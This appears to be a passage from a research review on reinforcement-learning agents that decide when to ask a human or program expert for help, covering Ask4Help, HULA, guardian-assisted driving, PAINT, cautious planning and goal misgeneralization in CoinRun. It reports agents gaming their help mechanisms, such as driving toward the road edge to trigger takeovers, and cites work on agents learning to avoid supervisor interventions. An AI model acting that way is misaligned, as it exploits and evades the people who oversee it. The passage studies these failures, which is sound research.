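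The share of expert steps is also a poor measure of how much work the expert did. In navigation, the expert took an average of 17 steps per task and the agent took 157. When Singh and colleagues tested a randomly moving agent, the expert needed 27 steps. The trained agent therefore reduced the expert's work by only about a third, although the expert's share fell from 99% to 12%. The share is so low mainly because the agent takes so many steps. If the agent took twice as many steps before each call, the share would fall by almost half without saving the expert any work.

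The average of 17 steps includes any tasks the agent finished without a call. EmbCLIP fails 48% of navigation tasks on its own. If the policy called the expert in exactly those tasks, the expert took about 36 steps in each, more than the 27 it needed for an average task from the start. Singh and colleagues don't report how many tasks included a call, and the harder tasks may have longer routes. Still, the policy seems to have learned mainly which tasks to hand over, rather than which few steps the agent needed help with.

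A rough calculation suggests how much choosing when to call the expert contributed. With the same average of 17 expert steps per task, a designer could instead hand a random 63% of tasks to the expert from the start. If the expert succeeded in 92% to 100% of these and the agent in 52.4% of the rest, overall success would be 77% to 82%, compared with 86.3% for the learned policy. By this estimate, choosing when to call accounts for 4 to 9 points of the 34-point gain, and most of the rest comes from having an expert do the work. The estimate depends on the 27-step figure, which comes from a pair that succeeded in only 76% of tasks.

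In one test, Singh and colleagues limited the expert's help to 20 steps per episode. The learned policy could then no longer hand over long tasks completely, but it still did better than threshold asking, succeeding in 70% of tasks compared with 61%.

Ask4Help also tested a fixed schedule, in which the agent took 10 to 40 steps, the expert took over for a set number of steps, and the episode then ended. The success rate was 46% to 50% with 20 expert steps and 73% to 82% with 40. These results are weaker evidence for learned timing than they appear, because the schedule gave the agent at most 40 steps to find the object, far fewer than its usual 157. A schedule that let the agent search longer before calling the expert would have been a harder baseline to beat.

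Other researchers have given the agent less credit for the expert's work. Danesh and colleagues relate the penalty for each expert step to the average reward the expert earns per step. If the expert normally earns 10 in 50 steps, the highest penalty is 0.2 per step. At that penalty, an agent that hands over the whole task earns about zero. In Ask4Help, the penalty for handing over a 27-step task is only 1.27, compared with 10 for failing it.

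Jiang and colleagues train their robot to predict how much progress it would make alone. They calculate the training targets from periods of autonomous operation, leaving out any time the robot spent following a person's waypoints. This doesn't fully separate the robot's own progress from the person's help either, because a robot that a person has just led out of a dead end gets full credit for the ground it covers afterwards. The problem is smaller in Zhang and colleagues' version of object navigation, where the helper gives only information and the agent makes every move itself.

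### Experts who make mistakes

During training, the expert was a program that computed the shortest path to the object, but a robot in a real home would have to rely on a person. Singh and colleagues therefore tested the trained navigation policy with experts that sometimes replaced the correct action with a random one. The policy had not been trained with such experts.

| Chance of a random action | Expert's share of steps | Success |
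|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 12.3% | 84.4% |
| 40% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 20.9% | 67.1% |
| No expert | 0% | 52.4% |

Even an expert that acted at random 80% of the time was better than none. One likely reason is that the expert works out each correct action from the agent's current position, so a wrong turn usually adds only a few steps. The policy also used the worst expert for almost twice as large a share of the steps. Chi and colleagues' trained agent likewise asked more often when its helper was less reliable.

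Singh and colleagues then had 11 members of their research organisation act as the expert in 131 episodes. When the policy asked for help, a red border appeared on the screen and the person steered the agent with the keyboard, using its camera view and a view of the home from above. The agent succeeded in 81.6% of these episodes, compared with 87.7% when the shortest-path program was the expert in the same episodes and 55.7% with no help. The gap between people and the program is only eight episodes, so it may be partly due to chance.

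Many of the failures with human experts happened because the person ended the episode when the object was in sight but more than a metre away. The tests with random actions probably don't cover this error. Singh and colleagues describe those actions as navigation actions, which apparently means moves and turns. The agent can recover from a wrong turn but not from ending the episode too early.

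## HULA: agents that plan on the expert's help

Ask4Help keeps its navigation agent frozen, so the agent can't change course to get more help, but an agent that learns to move and to call for help at the same time can. Singi and colleagues compared such an agent with their own design, HULA (Human-in-the-loop Uncertainty-aware Learning Agent), which trains without the expert. In one of their test worlds, the agent that had trained with the expert headed for dangerous places where it would call for help, while HULA went around them.

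### Estimating how uncertain the outcome is

HULA calls the expert when its return could turn out either very good or very bad. Its measure is the variance of the return, which describes how widely the results would spread if the agent carried on alone many times from the same situation:

variance = (average of the squared return) − (average return)².

A Q-learner already estimates the average return, Q. HULA also estimates the average squared return, M, and learns it in the same step-by-step way. If an action earns reward r and leads to a situation with estimates Q′ and M′, the new estimates are

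Q = r + γQ′ and M = r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′.

(The formula for M printed in the paper leaves out the r in the middle term, probably by mistake.)

Suppose an agent beside a trap is equally likely to reach the goal (return 1) or fall in (return 0). Then Q and M are both 0.5, and the variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. One safe move earlier, with γ = 0.9 and no reward for the move, Q is 0.45 and M is 0.405, so the variance is about 0.20. With a threshold of 0.22, HULA would call the expert when the agent is beside the trap but not one move earlier.

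In use, HULA computes the variance at every step, and the expert chooses the move if the variance is at or above the threshold ε. The designer can change ε after training to make HULA call the expert more or less often.

Variance doesn't always show how valuable help would be. An agent with a 95% chance of success and one with a 5% chance have the same variance, 0.0475, although the second has far more to gain from an expert. Singi and colleagues' argument that help can do less when the agent is sure of the outcome doesn't hold for an agent that is sure to fail. HULA's rule would work badly for Ask4Help's rearrangement agent, which failed 93% of the time.

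### HULA against an agent trained with a penalty

Singi and colleagues used three small grid worlds where the agent must reach a goal. In two of them, the trap world and the shortcut world, the agent knows its position but the ground is slippery. Its chosen move works 45% of the time, and otherwise it moves in a random direction. Stepping into a trap ends the episode. The expert's moves never slip, so calling the expert protects the agent from slipping as well as telling it where to go. In the third world, the agent sees only the 5-by-5 patch of cells around it and can't always tell where it is, while the expert sees everything.

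The baseline agent has an ask action with a request penalty. Singi and colleagues trained it many times with different penalties, tested HULA with different values of ε, and compared the two agents' returns at each number of calls. They left the penalty out of these returns, but this doesn't affect the comparison between agents that call equally often.

They also checked HULA's variance estimates by simulating many episodes and finding the cells where the variance was really highest.

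| World | Correct cells among HULA's top 5 | Among its top 10 | Higher return for the same number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 4 | 8 | About equal |
| Shortcut | 1 | 6 | Penalty-trained agent |
| Partial view | 4 | 7 | HULA with more than 2 and up to 8 calls, then about equal |

HULA did worst against its rival method in the world where its estimates were also least accurate, so some of its disadvantage there may come from asking for help in the wrong cells. Singi and colleagues instead attribute the disadvantage to the route HULA took.

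### Two routes through the shortcut world

The shortcut is an alley between traps. An agent that slips there will probably die, but an agent with the expert's help can pass safely. HULA never has an expert while it learns to move, so it learns to avoid the alley. The penalty-trained agent learns that it can call the expert there, so it goes in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without help the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the long way round and 30% of the time in the alley, but that three calls raise the alley's success rate to 95%. If success is worth 1, the alley with help is worth 0.95 minus three penalties, so the penalty-trained agent should take it whenever the penalty is below 0.05. HULA compares the success rates without help, 0.8 and 0.3, and takes the long way. Lowering ε makes it call more often along that route but doesn't make it reconsider the route.

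Singi and colleagues illustrate this with example episodes but don't count how often each agent entered the alley, so the size of the effect is unknown. HULA did call the expert in the riskiest cells, such as those between two traps, and both agents completed the task from there.

### Fault or correct answer

The penalty-trained agent could have taken the longer route without help, so its behaviour is exploitation in the sense of gaining reward by seeking unnecessary help. That behaviour is also the correct solution to the problem it was given. The agent earned a higher return than HULA with the same number of calls, so it made better use of the expert's time. HULA had no information about what a call could do, so its detour wasn't a way of sparing the expert.

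The behaviour is a fault only if the penalty is smaller than the real burden on the expert. If the burden of each call in the example is equivalent to 0.1, the alley is worth only 0.65 and the agent should go round, but an agent trained with a penalty of 0.03 would still go through. The designer should then raise the penalty, because the agent has correctly learned from the reward it was given.

The best route also depends on whether the expert is available. With a penalty of 0.03, the alley is worth 0.86 if the expert answers and 0.3 if nobody does. If the agent finds out only after entering the alley, the long way is better when the expert is absent more than about 11% of the time. Singi and colleagues' expert was always present, so their agent had no incentive to learn to avoid the alley for this reason, and they didn't test it with the expert absent.

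The choice of learning algorithm also affects whether an agent plans around other people's interventions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what common reinforcement learning algorithms eventually learn when a supervisor sometimes replaces the agent's action. Some algorithms lead to agents that completely ignore the replacements, while others lead to agents that try, to varying degrees, to avoid replacements that reduce their reward. The paper studied interventions an agent might have reason to avoid, but the shortcut world raises the same issue for help the agent benefits from. A designer who doesn't want the agent to count on help can train it without any, as Singi and colleagues did with HULA, and accept a lower return where help would have opened a better route.

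### Call budgets and the price of training

The shortcut world was the one grid world where no penalty produced a two-call solution. Singi and colleagues attribute this to the distorting effect of a high penalty, but there may be a simpler explanation. Suppose the best achievable returns before penalties are 0.70, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.95 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls. Two calls beat three only if the penalty per call is above 0.15, and beat none only if it is below 0.05. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so even a perfect learner would never settle on two calls. This happens whenever the last call in a series adds more to the return than the earlier ones, which is likely in an alley where one unprotected step can be fatal.

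HULA avoids the problem because ε has no effect on how it learns to move. Singi and colleagues report that it performed reasonably across different call budgets. But the threshold doesn't guarantee a particular number of calls per episode, because the number depends on where the agent slips.

In the slippery worlds, each penalty-trained agent made about 70,000 calls to the expert during training. If a person took five seconds to answer each call, that would be 97 hours for a single value of the penalty. HULA needed no such calls, which may matter more than the difference in returns for a robot that has to learn from people. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (2025) describes a later method that also asks for help when the robot is uncertain, but learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error.

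### Three behaviours called exploitation

Researchers describe agents as exploiting, abusing or over-relying on a helper in at least three situations, and each needs its own test:

- Seeking out help: the agent steers towards situations in which it will get help. The test is how often it goes there compared with an agent that trained without a helper.
- Failing to develop skill: the agent learns less about the task because the helper does the difficult parts. The test is to compare it, working alone, with an agent that had the same amount of training without help.
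- Collapsing when help is absent: the agent does much worse without the helper because its behaviour depends on getting answers. The test is to remove the helper without warning.

An agent may do one of these without the others. The penalty-trained agent in the shortcut world seeks out help, but it may also know the long way round and take it if it learns in advance that the expert is away. Another agent may know how to search a room but fail because it stands waiting for an answer.

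### Drivers that head for the edge of the road

The clearest measurements of agents seeking out help come from simulated driving. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a driving agent with a guardian, an expert program that takes control whenever the agent picks an action it would be very unlikely to choose itself. The agent earns reward for progress along the road even while the guardian is driving.

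Peng and colleagues normally limit how often the guardian takes over in an episode. When they removed the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent and the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. In tests without the guardian, it completed none of its drives, while the agent trained with the limit completed 85%. They trained each version five times.

A penalty enforces the limit on takeovers. During training, it rises while the agent causes too many and falls when there are few enough, so nobody has to find the right value by trial and error. The adjustment has to be stable. With a simpler rule, the success rate fell to 67%.

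*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) found the same behaviour with a person as the guardian. Its agent has no reward for driving and learns to prefer the person's actions to its own rejected ones. Without a penalty for takeovers, the agent drove towards the edge of the road and succeeded in 0% of its drives when alone, compared with 83% for the full method. Li, Peng and Zhou ran the version without the penalty only once because running it took up a person's time.

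Li and colleagues penalize the agent according to how much its action differs from the person's. The penalty is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only to the first step of each takeover. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, the agent learned to stay at its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to human reaction time. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty then punishes the correction.

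*HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports the same tendency to drive towards the road's edge in a similar system. However, its figures for three reduced versions of the method are almost identical to those of Li and colleagues, so it may add little independent evidence.

These agents have no ask action and can trigger a takeover only by driving dangerously, so the experiments show how strong the incentive to trigger one is, but not how an agent that could ask for help would respond to it. They do show that the exploitative policies Nguyen and colleagues feared when they designed VNLA can arise in practice. Nobody seems to have made the equivalent measurement for an agent that asks, by comparing how often it and an agent trained alone visit places where help is beneficial.

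### Learning less because someone else does the work

The Tower of Hanoi learner whose expert played every other turn is a direct example of help slowing learning. According to *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?*, an unhelped learner overtook it after about 400 games. However, the helped learner didn't ask for help and couldn't have refused it.

*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that learned to find goals in a set of rooms by following a teacher. It could also follow the teacher through a larger set of rooms it had never seen. But when the teacher was gone, it went only to goals it could see, and otherwise waited in the starting room for the teacher to appear. It had learned little about the rooms because it had never needed to. Hiding the teacher more and more often during further training taught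 the agent to find goals without the teacher.

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, alternated between training agents beside experts and training them alone, also to keep them from relying on the experts. These agents did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. Training beside an expert can therefore improve an agent's own skill, provided the agent also practises alone.

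In both studies, the agents watched an expert but could not ask for anything. The closest evidence about asking comes from Kolb and colleagues' BabyAI learner, which at first depended on its guide but did so less over time under a penalty on requests.

### When the helper is away

Zhang and colleagues measured how an agent that asks for help performs when it loses its helper. The agent searches simulated kitchens for an object, such as an apple, and can ask the helper to mark the object in the agent's camera image. It receives a reward of 10 for success and loses 0.01 for each time step, including steps spent asking. A request is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points.

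They trained one agent without a helper, one with a helper who was always present, and two with a helper who was present in 25% or 75% of training episodes. The last two received a signal indicating whether the helper was present. The table gives success rates.

| Helper in training | Helper in test | Seen kitchens and objects | New kitchens | New objects | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Absent | 35.2% | 18.6% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
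| Always | Absent | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 25% of episodes | Absent | 40.6% | 23.1% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| 75% of episodes | Absent | 33.9% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| Always | Present | 70.9% | 71.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| 25% of episodes | Present | 51.6% | 35.7% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| 75% of episodes | Present | 72.1% | 50.1% | 24.8% | 8.6% |

The agent that had always had a helper fell from 70.9% to 4.8% in familiar kitchens when the helper was removed, far below the 35.2% of an agent that had never had help. One likely reason is that it had learned to approach and stop only after an answer marked the object, so without answers it did neither. The test can't show whether it also lacked the skill to search alone. A little more training without the helper would help to settle this, because an agent that already had the skill should recover quickly.

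Training with a part-time helper prevented the collapse. In familiar kitchens, the agent trained with a helper in 75% of episodes did about as well alone as the never-helped agent, and about as well with help as the always-helped one. But it made less use of help in new kitchens. With the helper present, it succeeded 21 percentage points less often there than the always-helped agent, and when the object was also new, it did worse than the never-helped agent.

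The agent gets a signal about the helper's presence, which makes the problem easier than in a home, where a person may seem available and then not answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this case.

In familiar kitchens, the agent with a helper in every episode spent 35% of its actions asking for help, and 58% of those requests were unnecessary, meaning that its earlier observations had already ruled out nearly all the places the object could be. The agent with a helper in 25% of episodes spent 16% of its actions asking, but 86% of its requests were unnecessary. This measure assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen, so it probably overstates how many requests were unnecessary. Even so, the penalty for asking was so small that the agents had little reason to be selective.

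### Penalising the need for rescue

Another approach penalises the situations in which the agent needs help, instead of the requests. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) applies this to robots that can get permanently stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Someone then has to put everything back before the robot can continue learning. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise these irreversible states, and the agent asks for a reset when the classifier gives less than a 50% chance that it can still recover.

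In an irreversible state, the agent receives a reward slightly below the task's minimum at every step from then on. If task rewards range from 0 to 1, the stuck reward is −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then getting stuck has a value of −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10. Any course of action that avoids getting stuck has a value of at least 0, so the agent learns to stay away from places where it would need rescue. The value of getting stuck is calculated as if the agent stayed there forever, even though a person will reset it, so the prospect of rescue doesn't raise the agent's estimate.

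The classifier learns from labels that a person supplies at each reset. Once the agent is stuck it stays stuck, so the person only has to find the moment when it happened. A binary search of the recording takes about 10 checks for 1,000 steps. In a maze with trenches, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 steps. The agent can also move at random for a while between asking for help and being rescued, which gives the classifier more examples of stuck states. The maze agent learned less efficiently without this random movement.

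In two tasks with a robot arm, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets over training, and requests levelled off as the agent learned. Earlier methods that also asked for resets needed many more, up to 15 times as many. They differed from PAINT in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the penalty on stuck states. Xie and colleagues also didn't set out to test whether an agent without this penalty would seek rescue. A reset only returns the agent to the start, so the agent would usually gain less from it than from an expert who finishes the task.

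The drawback is that the agent may avoid too much. In the maze, the classifier marked every area away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues point out that this helped, because the agent had no need to explore those areas. It would hurt if the goal later moved to one of them. In the shortcut world, a penalty on every cell where the agent needs the expert would have sent it the long way round, even when the expert was available and the alley was the better route.

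## Asking in environments the agent was never trained in

VNLA and HANNA tested their agents in houses the agents had not seen, but the rooms and objects were of the same kinds as in training. A larger change can make the signal an agent uses to decide when to ask unreliable. Researchers have tested this with images unlike any in the training data, with a game in which the goal has moved, and with experts the agent first meets after training.

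### Planning for the worst of several reward models

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) train an agent on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten of its eleven actions each name a digit, earning a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. The agent sees only numbered actions and their rewards, so nothing marks this action as special. They then test the agent on pictures of clothing or letters.

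A neural network trained to predict rewards from images of digits will also predict them for an image of a boot, and it may be badly wrong. For example, it might predict a reward of 0.9 for calling the boot a "5". An agent that relied on a single such network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing images.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore train 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. The networks agree about digits, because they have all learned the right answers, but disagree about which label would earn a reward for a boot, because their training did not determine it. They still agree about asking, which earned 0.25 whatever the image.

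The agent plans with a method called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization. It draws N networks at random, finds the k under which its current policy would earn least, changes the policy to do better under those k, and repeats this 100 times. The most cautious version uses the worst 1 of 20. (The cautious plant-watering robot described earlier planned for the worst 1 of 10.)

Suppose three networks predict values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 for calling the boot a "5", and all three predict 0.25 for asking. The label's average value is 0.57, so an agent that plans for the average will guess. Its worst-case value is 0.1, so a cautious agent will ask, even though nobody wrote a rule about unfamiliar images.

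The table shows how often agents asked for help. The cautious agent planned either for the whole set of images or for each image separately.

| Images | Trusts one network | Worst 1 of 20, all images at once | Worst 1 of 20, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | Almost never | Almost never | 2% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |
| Clothing | About 2% | 29% | 89% |

The two ways of planning differ so much because a network that predicts a low reward for one image may predict a high reward for another. Suppose network A predicts 0.9 for the agent's guess about a boot and 0 for its guess about a shirt, while network B predicts the reverse. If the agent plans for both images together, guessing earns an average of 0.45 under either network, which is more than the 0.25 for asking, so it guesses twice. If it plans for each image separately, the worst prediction is 0 both times,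 so it asks twice. A robot that meets one strange object at a time is closer to the second case, but it would have to plan again for each object.

The caution did little harm on familiar material, where every agent still labelled 96% to 99% of new digits correctly. When the most cautious agent guessed at a letter, it was usually one that looks like a digit, such as o, s or z. A boot has no correct digit, so the study gives no score for clothing images, which makes it harder to judge whether the agent asked about them often enough.

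Agents also need enough data to learn caution. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on 1% of the digits showed no caution, because their networks had not learned that asking earns a steady reward. With 10% of the digits, agents that planned cautiously asked more often than with the full set. The networks had probably seen enough data for their predictions to agree about asking, but not about much else.

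### When nobody is there to ask

In a harder version, the image includes a signal that shows whether help is available. Asking earns 0.05 if it is and loses 1.22 if it isn't. The rewards for labels also vary by digit. Naming digit *a* correctly earns *a* + 1, and naming it wrongly loses (*a* + 2)/9, so a wrong "0" loses 0.22 and a wrong "9" loses 1.22. An agent that gives each digit a 10% chance expects to lose 0.1 whichever label it picks, so low labels are safer only in that a wrong one loses less.

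When help was available, the cautious agents asked about clothing much more often than the others did. When it wasn't, they never asked and moved towards the low labels instead. Zhang and colleagues' always-helped agent seemed to lack such a fallback when its helper disappeared. But the cautious agents had learned in training what reward asking brings when no helper is present, so the test doesn't show what they would do if a helper unexpectedly failed to answer.

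Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car that can't ask for help. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, so the agents couldn't learn from the rewards whether hitting one on the road would be bad. In the test, obstacles appeared on the road. Agents that ignored the uncertainty almost always drove at full speed, while cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had learned to associate low reward with the obstacle itself, and the cautious agents planned for the possibility that those networks were correct.

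The method works as long as the networks' outputs differ in the new situation and the agent can plan with all of them. In the experiments, the agent stored its policy in a table and had an accurate model of how its actions would change the world. Most reinforcement learners instead have a single policy, which may reflect only one interpretation of an ambiguous reward.

### An agent that is sure of the wrong goal

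CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent trained on them learns to run right. When the coin is in the middle of a level, the agent jumps over it and keeps going. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The agent still plays skilfully, so its behaviour before it passes the coin gives little sign that it has learned the wrong goal.

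Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could correct this. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move. Reaching the coin earned 10 and any other outcome earned 0. Requests carried no penalty, so the researchers compared methods by how often the agent reached the coin when it asked on the same share of time steps. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

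They began with five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's choice of move, including the probability of its most likely move and the entropy over all moves. They set the thresholds for asking from the agent's uncertainty in training. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent would have asked on the most uncertain 20% of training steps. In the changed levels, it asked on close to 20% of steps with this threshold, and the other percentiles matched similarly. By these measures, the agent was about as confident in levels where it had the wrong goal as in levels where it had the right one.

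Using any of the five measures to decide when to ask led to better results than never asking. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and few near the coin. The measures show whether the agent has a clear next move towards the goal it has learned. An agent that has learned to run right has a clear next move even when a coin is in the way. Its next move becomes unclear only at the wall, when the level fails to end, and by then it has already missed the coin.

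Asking at random worked significantly better at the same asking rate. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the mentor earlier, before the agent has passed the coin. Suppose there are only five steps when the agent is close enough to the coin to be redirected. An agent that asks on a random 20% of steps has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of asking at least once during those five, while an agent that saves its requests for the wall has almost no chance of asking in time.

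### Looking for what is unusual

An agent's observations might show that its environment has changed even when its confidence doesn't. Trinh and colleagues tried detecting the change with Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map ordinary observations close to a single point and treats those that land far away as anomalies. They trained it on observations from the original levels and had the agent ask for help whenever a new observation landed far from that point.

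When given raw images, the detector barely improved on the confidence measures, possibly because a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background and the monsters. When given the agent's internal features (the numbers its network computes from the image), it did about as well as random asking. These requests were spread through the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between their timing and the coin's appearance, so the detector may have succeeded for the same reason as random asking.

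To find out how much better an asking policy could be, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two policies in the changed levels, with the mentor present. Because these policies trained on the levels used to test them, their results serve only as a target for other methods. Both policies did far better than random asking, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

| What the asking policy receives | Asking rate, coin in view | Asking rate, no coin in view |
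|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the image asked for help only when the coin was visible. The policy that received the agent's features tended to ask near ledges. Coins often lie on ledges, so having the mentor decide whether and how far to jump there was likely to bring the agent to a coin.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn every reward by running right, so it had no need to notice the coin. If the features don't represent the coin, no asking rule that uses only those features can respond to it. The evidence is indirect, because a policy may ignore information that is present but hard to extract. A direct test would train a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features. The result also shows that an agent can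 ask at useful moments without recognising its mistake, though this agent had to practise in the changed levels to learn where those moments were.

Another response is to prevent the mistake in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of an agent that should find cheese but could learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. An adversary designs training levels in which the agent loses as much reward as possible compared with the best policy. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary places the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to look for it. This only works if the simulator can produce levels that expose the mistake, so it can't prevent mistakes that depend on something the designer left out. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict from an agent's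 training history which goal it will pursue in a new environment. A good prediction could warn a designer about a mistake that the agent would make without being uncertain.

### An expert the agent has never met

The same four researchers then built a benchmark to find out whether these problems extend beyond one game. Danesh and colleagues call the task Yield and Request Control. A novice and an expert share one body, such as a game character or a robot arm, and at every step an asking policy decides which of them acts. In the hardest version, which the published paper, *YRC-Bench* (2025), calls YRC-0, the expert is absent throughout training:

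1. The novice learns to do the training tasks well.
2. The designer builds an asking policy using only the novice and those tasks.
3. The novice faces changed tasks, and an expert who has mastered them is now available.

The asking policy can use the observation and the novice's internal computations, but not the expert's internal computations. It therefore has to cope with new tasks and a new expert at the same time. HULA also trained without its expert, but Singi and colleagues tested it in the same environments it had trained in.

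The benchmark has 19 environments from three collections. Three are grid worlds from MiniGrid, where the mazes change size. Eleven are video games from Procgen, including CoinRun. The other five are robot-arm tasks from CLIPort, such as stacking a pyramid from blocks in new colours. The CoinRun test changes the levels' difficulty rather than moving the coin to random places, so it doesn't repeat Trinh and colleagues' experiment. In MiniGrid and Procgen, the expert is an agent trained on the changed tasks, and in CLIPort it is a hand-written program.

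Because some users value an expert's time more than others, Danesh and colleagues test each policy at six different penalties per expert step, ranging from one-sixth of the expert's average reward per step to all of it. They combine the results into one score, so a method that does well only when the penalty is low scores badly overall.

### Rehearsing with a weaker novice

Most rules for when to ask for help have a threshold. Trying several values on the training tasks is a poor way to choose it, because the novice does those tasks well and there is no expert to call, so the best threshold there would be one at which the novice never asks.

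Danesh and colleagues work around this problem by simulating the situation with the training tasks. They train a weaker novice on only a few of these tasks, so that it does badly on the full set. The original novice, which does well on the full set, acts as the expert. The designer can then try different thresholds with this pair and keep the one that scores best.

The rehearsal works only if the weaker novice struggles about as much as the real one will later. Danesh and colleagues require it to earn no more than half the reward the original novice earns on the training tasks, and no more than five times what the original earns on the changed ones. If the original earns 8 in training and 1 afterwards, the weaker novice may earn up to 4. This is a loose match, and checking it requires knowing how badly the original novice does on the changed tasks, which a designer may not know in advance.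 They also left out environments that didn't meet these conditions, and the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those, so the reported results may make the rehearsal look more reliable than it would be elsewhere.

### No method wins everywhere

The comparison covers 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies.

| Family | Methods | How it decides who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 3 | Always the expert, always the novice, or a coin toss at each step |
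| Tuned random asking | 1 | Calls the expert with a probability chosen in the rehearsal |
| Confidence thresholds | 5 | Calls when the novice's move probabilities, or the scores behind them, suggest doubt |
| Anomaly detection (Deep SVDD) | 7 | Calls when the input looks unlike the training data |
| Reinforcement learning oracle | 7 | Learns on the changed tasks with the expert present |

Anomaly detection and the oracle each have seven versions, one for every combination of three inputs: the raw observation, the novice's internal features and its move probabilities. The oracle breaks the benchmark's rules and shows only what a better asking policy could achieve.

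In the first version of the study, from February 2025, no method came top in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Where several methods scored about the same, chance may have decided which came top, so the lack of an overall winner doesn't show that each environment needs its own method. Tuned random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Learned timing had clearly beaten random asking in the simulated houses, but those asking policies had trained with help available or with a teacher that marked when to ask. Without either, the designer has to guess which signal will show that the novice needs help.

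Methods tuned with the rehearsal came top in 14 of the 19 environments, which Danesh and colleagues count as a success for the rehearsal. But 13 of the 16 methods other than the oracle used it, so they would have come top in about 15 environments if the winner were random. A better test was to choose thresholds using the real expert and the changed tasks instead of the rehearsal. This improved the results very little, except in CoinRun and another video game, Bossfight, so the rehearsal was usually good enough for picking a threshold.

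The larger problem was that existing threshold methods often fell well short of the oracle, especially in the video games and robot-arm tasks. When Danesh and colleagues took the candidate policies from the oracle but still used the rehearsal to choose among them, results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a single cutoff on a single measure is too simple for deciding well when to ask for help, and recommend richer policies.

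But the oracle's candidates also had the advantage of training on the changed tasks with the real expert, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that experience and how much from a richer kind of policy. One way to find out would be to train the same kind of neural network in the rehearsal, with the weaker novice and the stand-in expert. Danesh and colleagues mention reinforcement learning without the oracle's access as future work.

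### The cost of switching and the quality of the helper

Random asking might look less impressive if the penalties reflected interruptions, because it often calls the expert for a single step, which would be tiresome for a person. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation for a software package for the same problem, adds a penalty for each change of control. Suppose each expert step has a penalty of 0.1 and each switch has a penalty of 0.5. Ten expert steps in one takeover have a total penalty of 2, including the switches at the start and end, while ten separate one-step takeovers have a total of 11. An agent that asks on a random 20% of 100 steps would switch about 32 times.

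The benchmark's experts are also always good at the changed tasks, whereas a person who knows one building may be a poor guide to the next. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several locations in the right order, beside a partner that knew the order. The agent earned reward only for its own correct visits, but it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then paired it with an "anti-expert" that visited the locations in the worst possible order, which made following the partner the wrong goal. The agent could see the penalties for its wrong visits, which should have made it doubt its partner. An agent that learns to ask for help from helpers who are always reliable has no more reason than this one did to learn to use such information.
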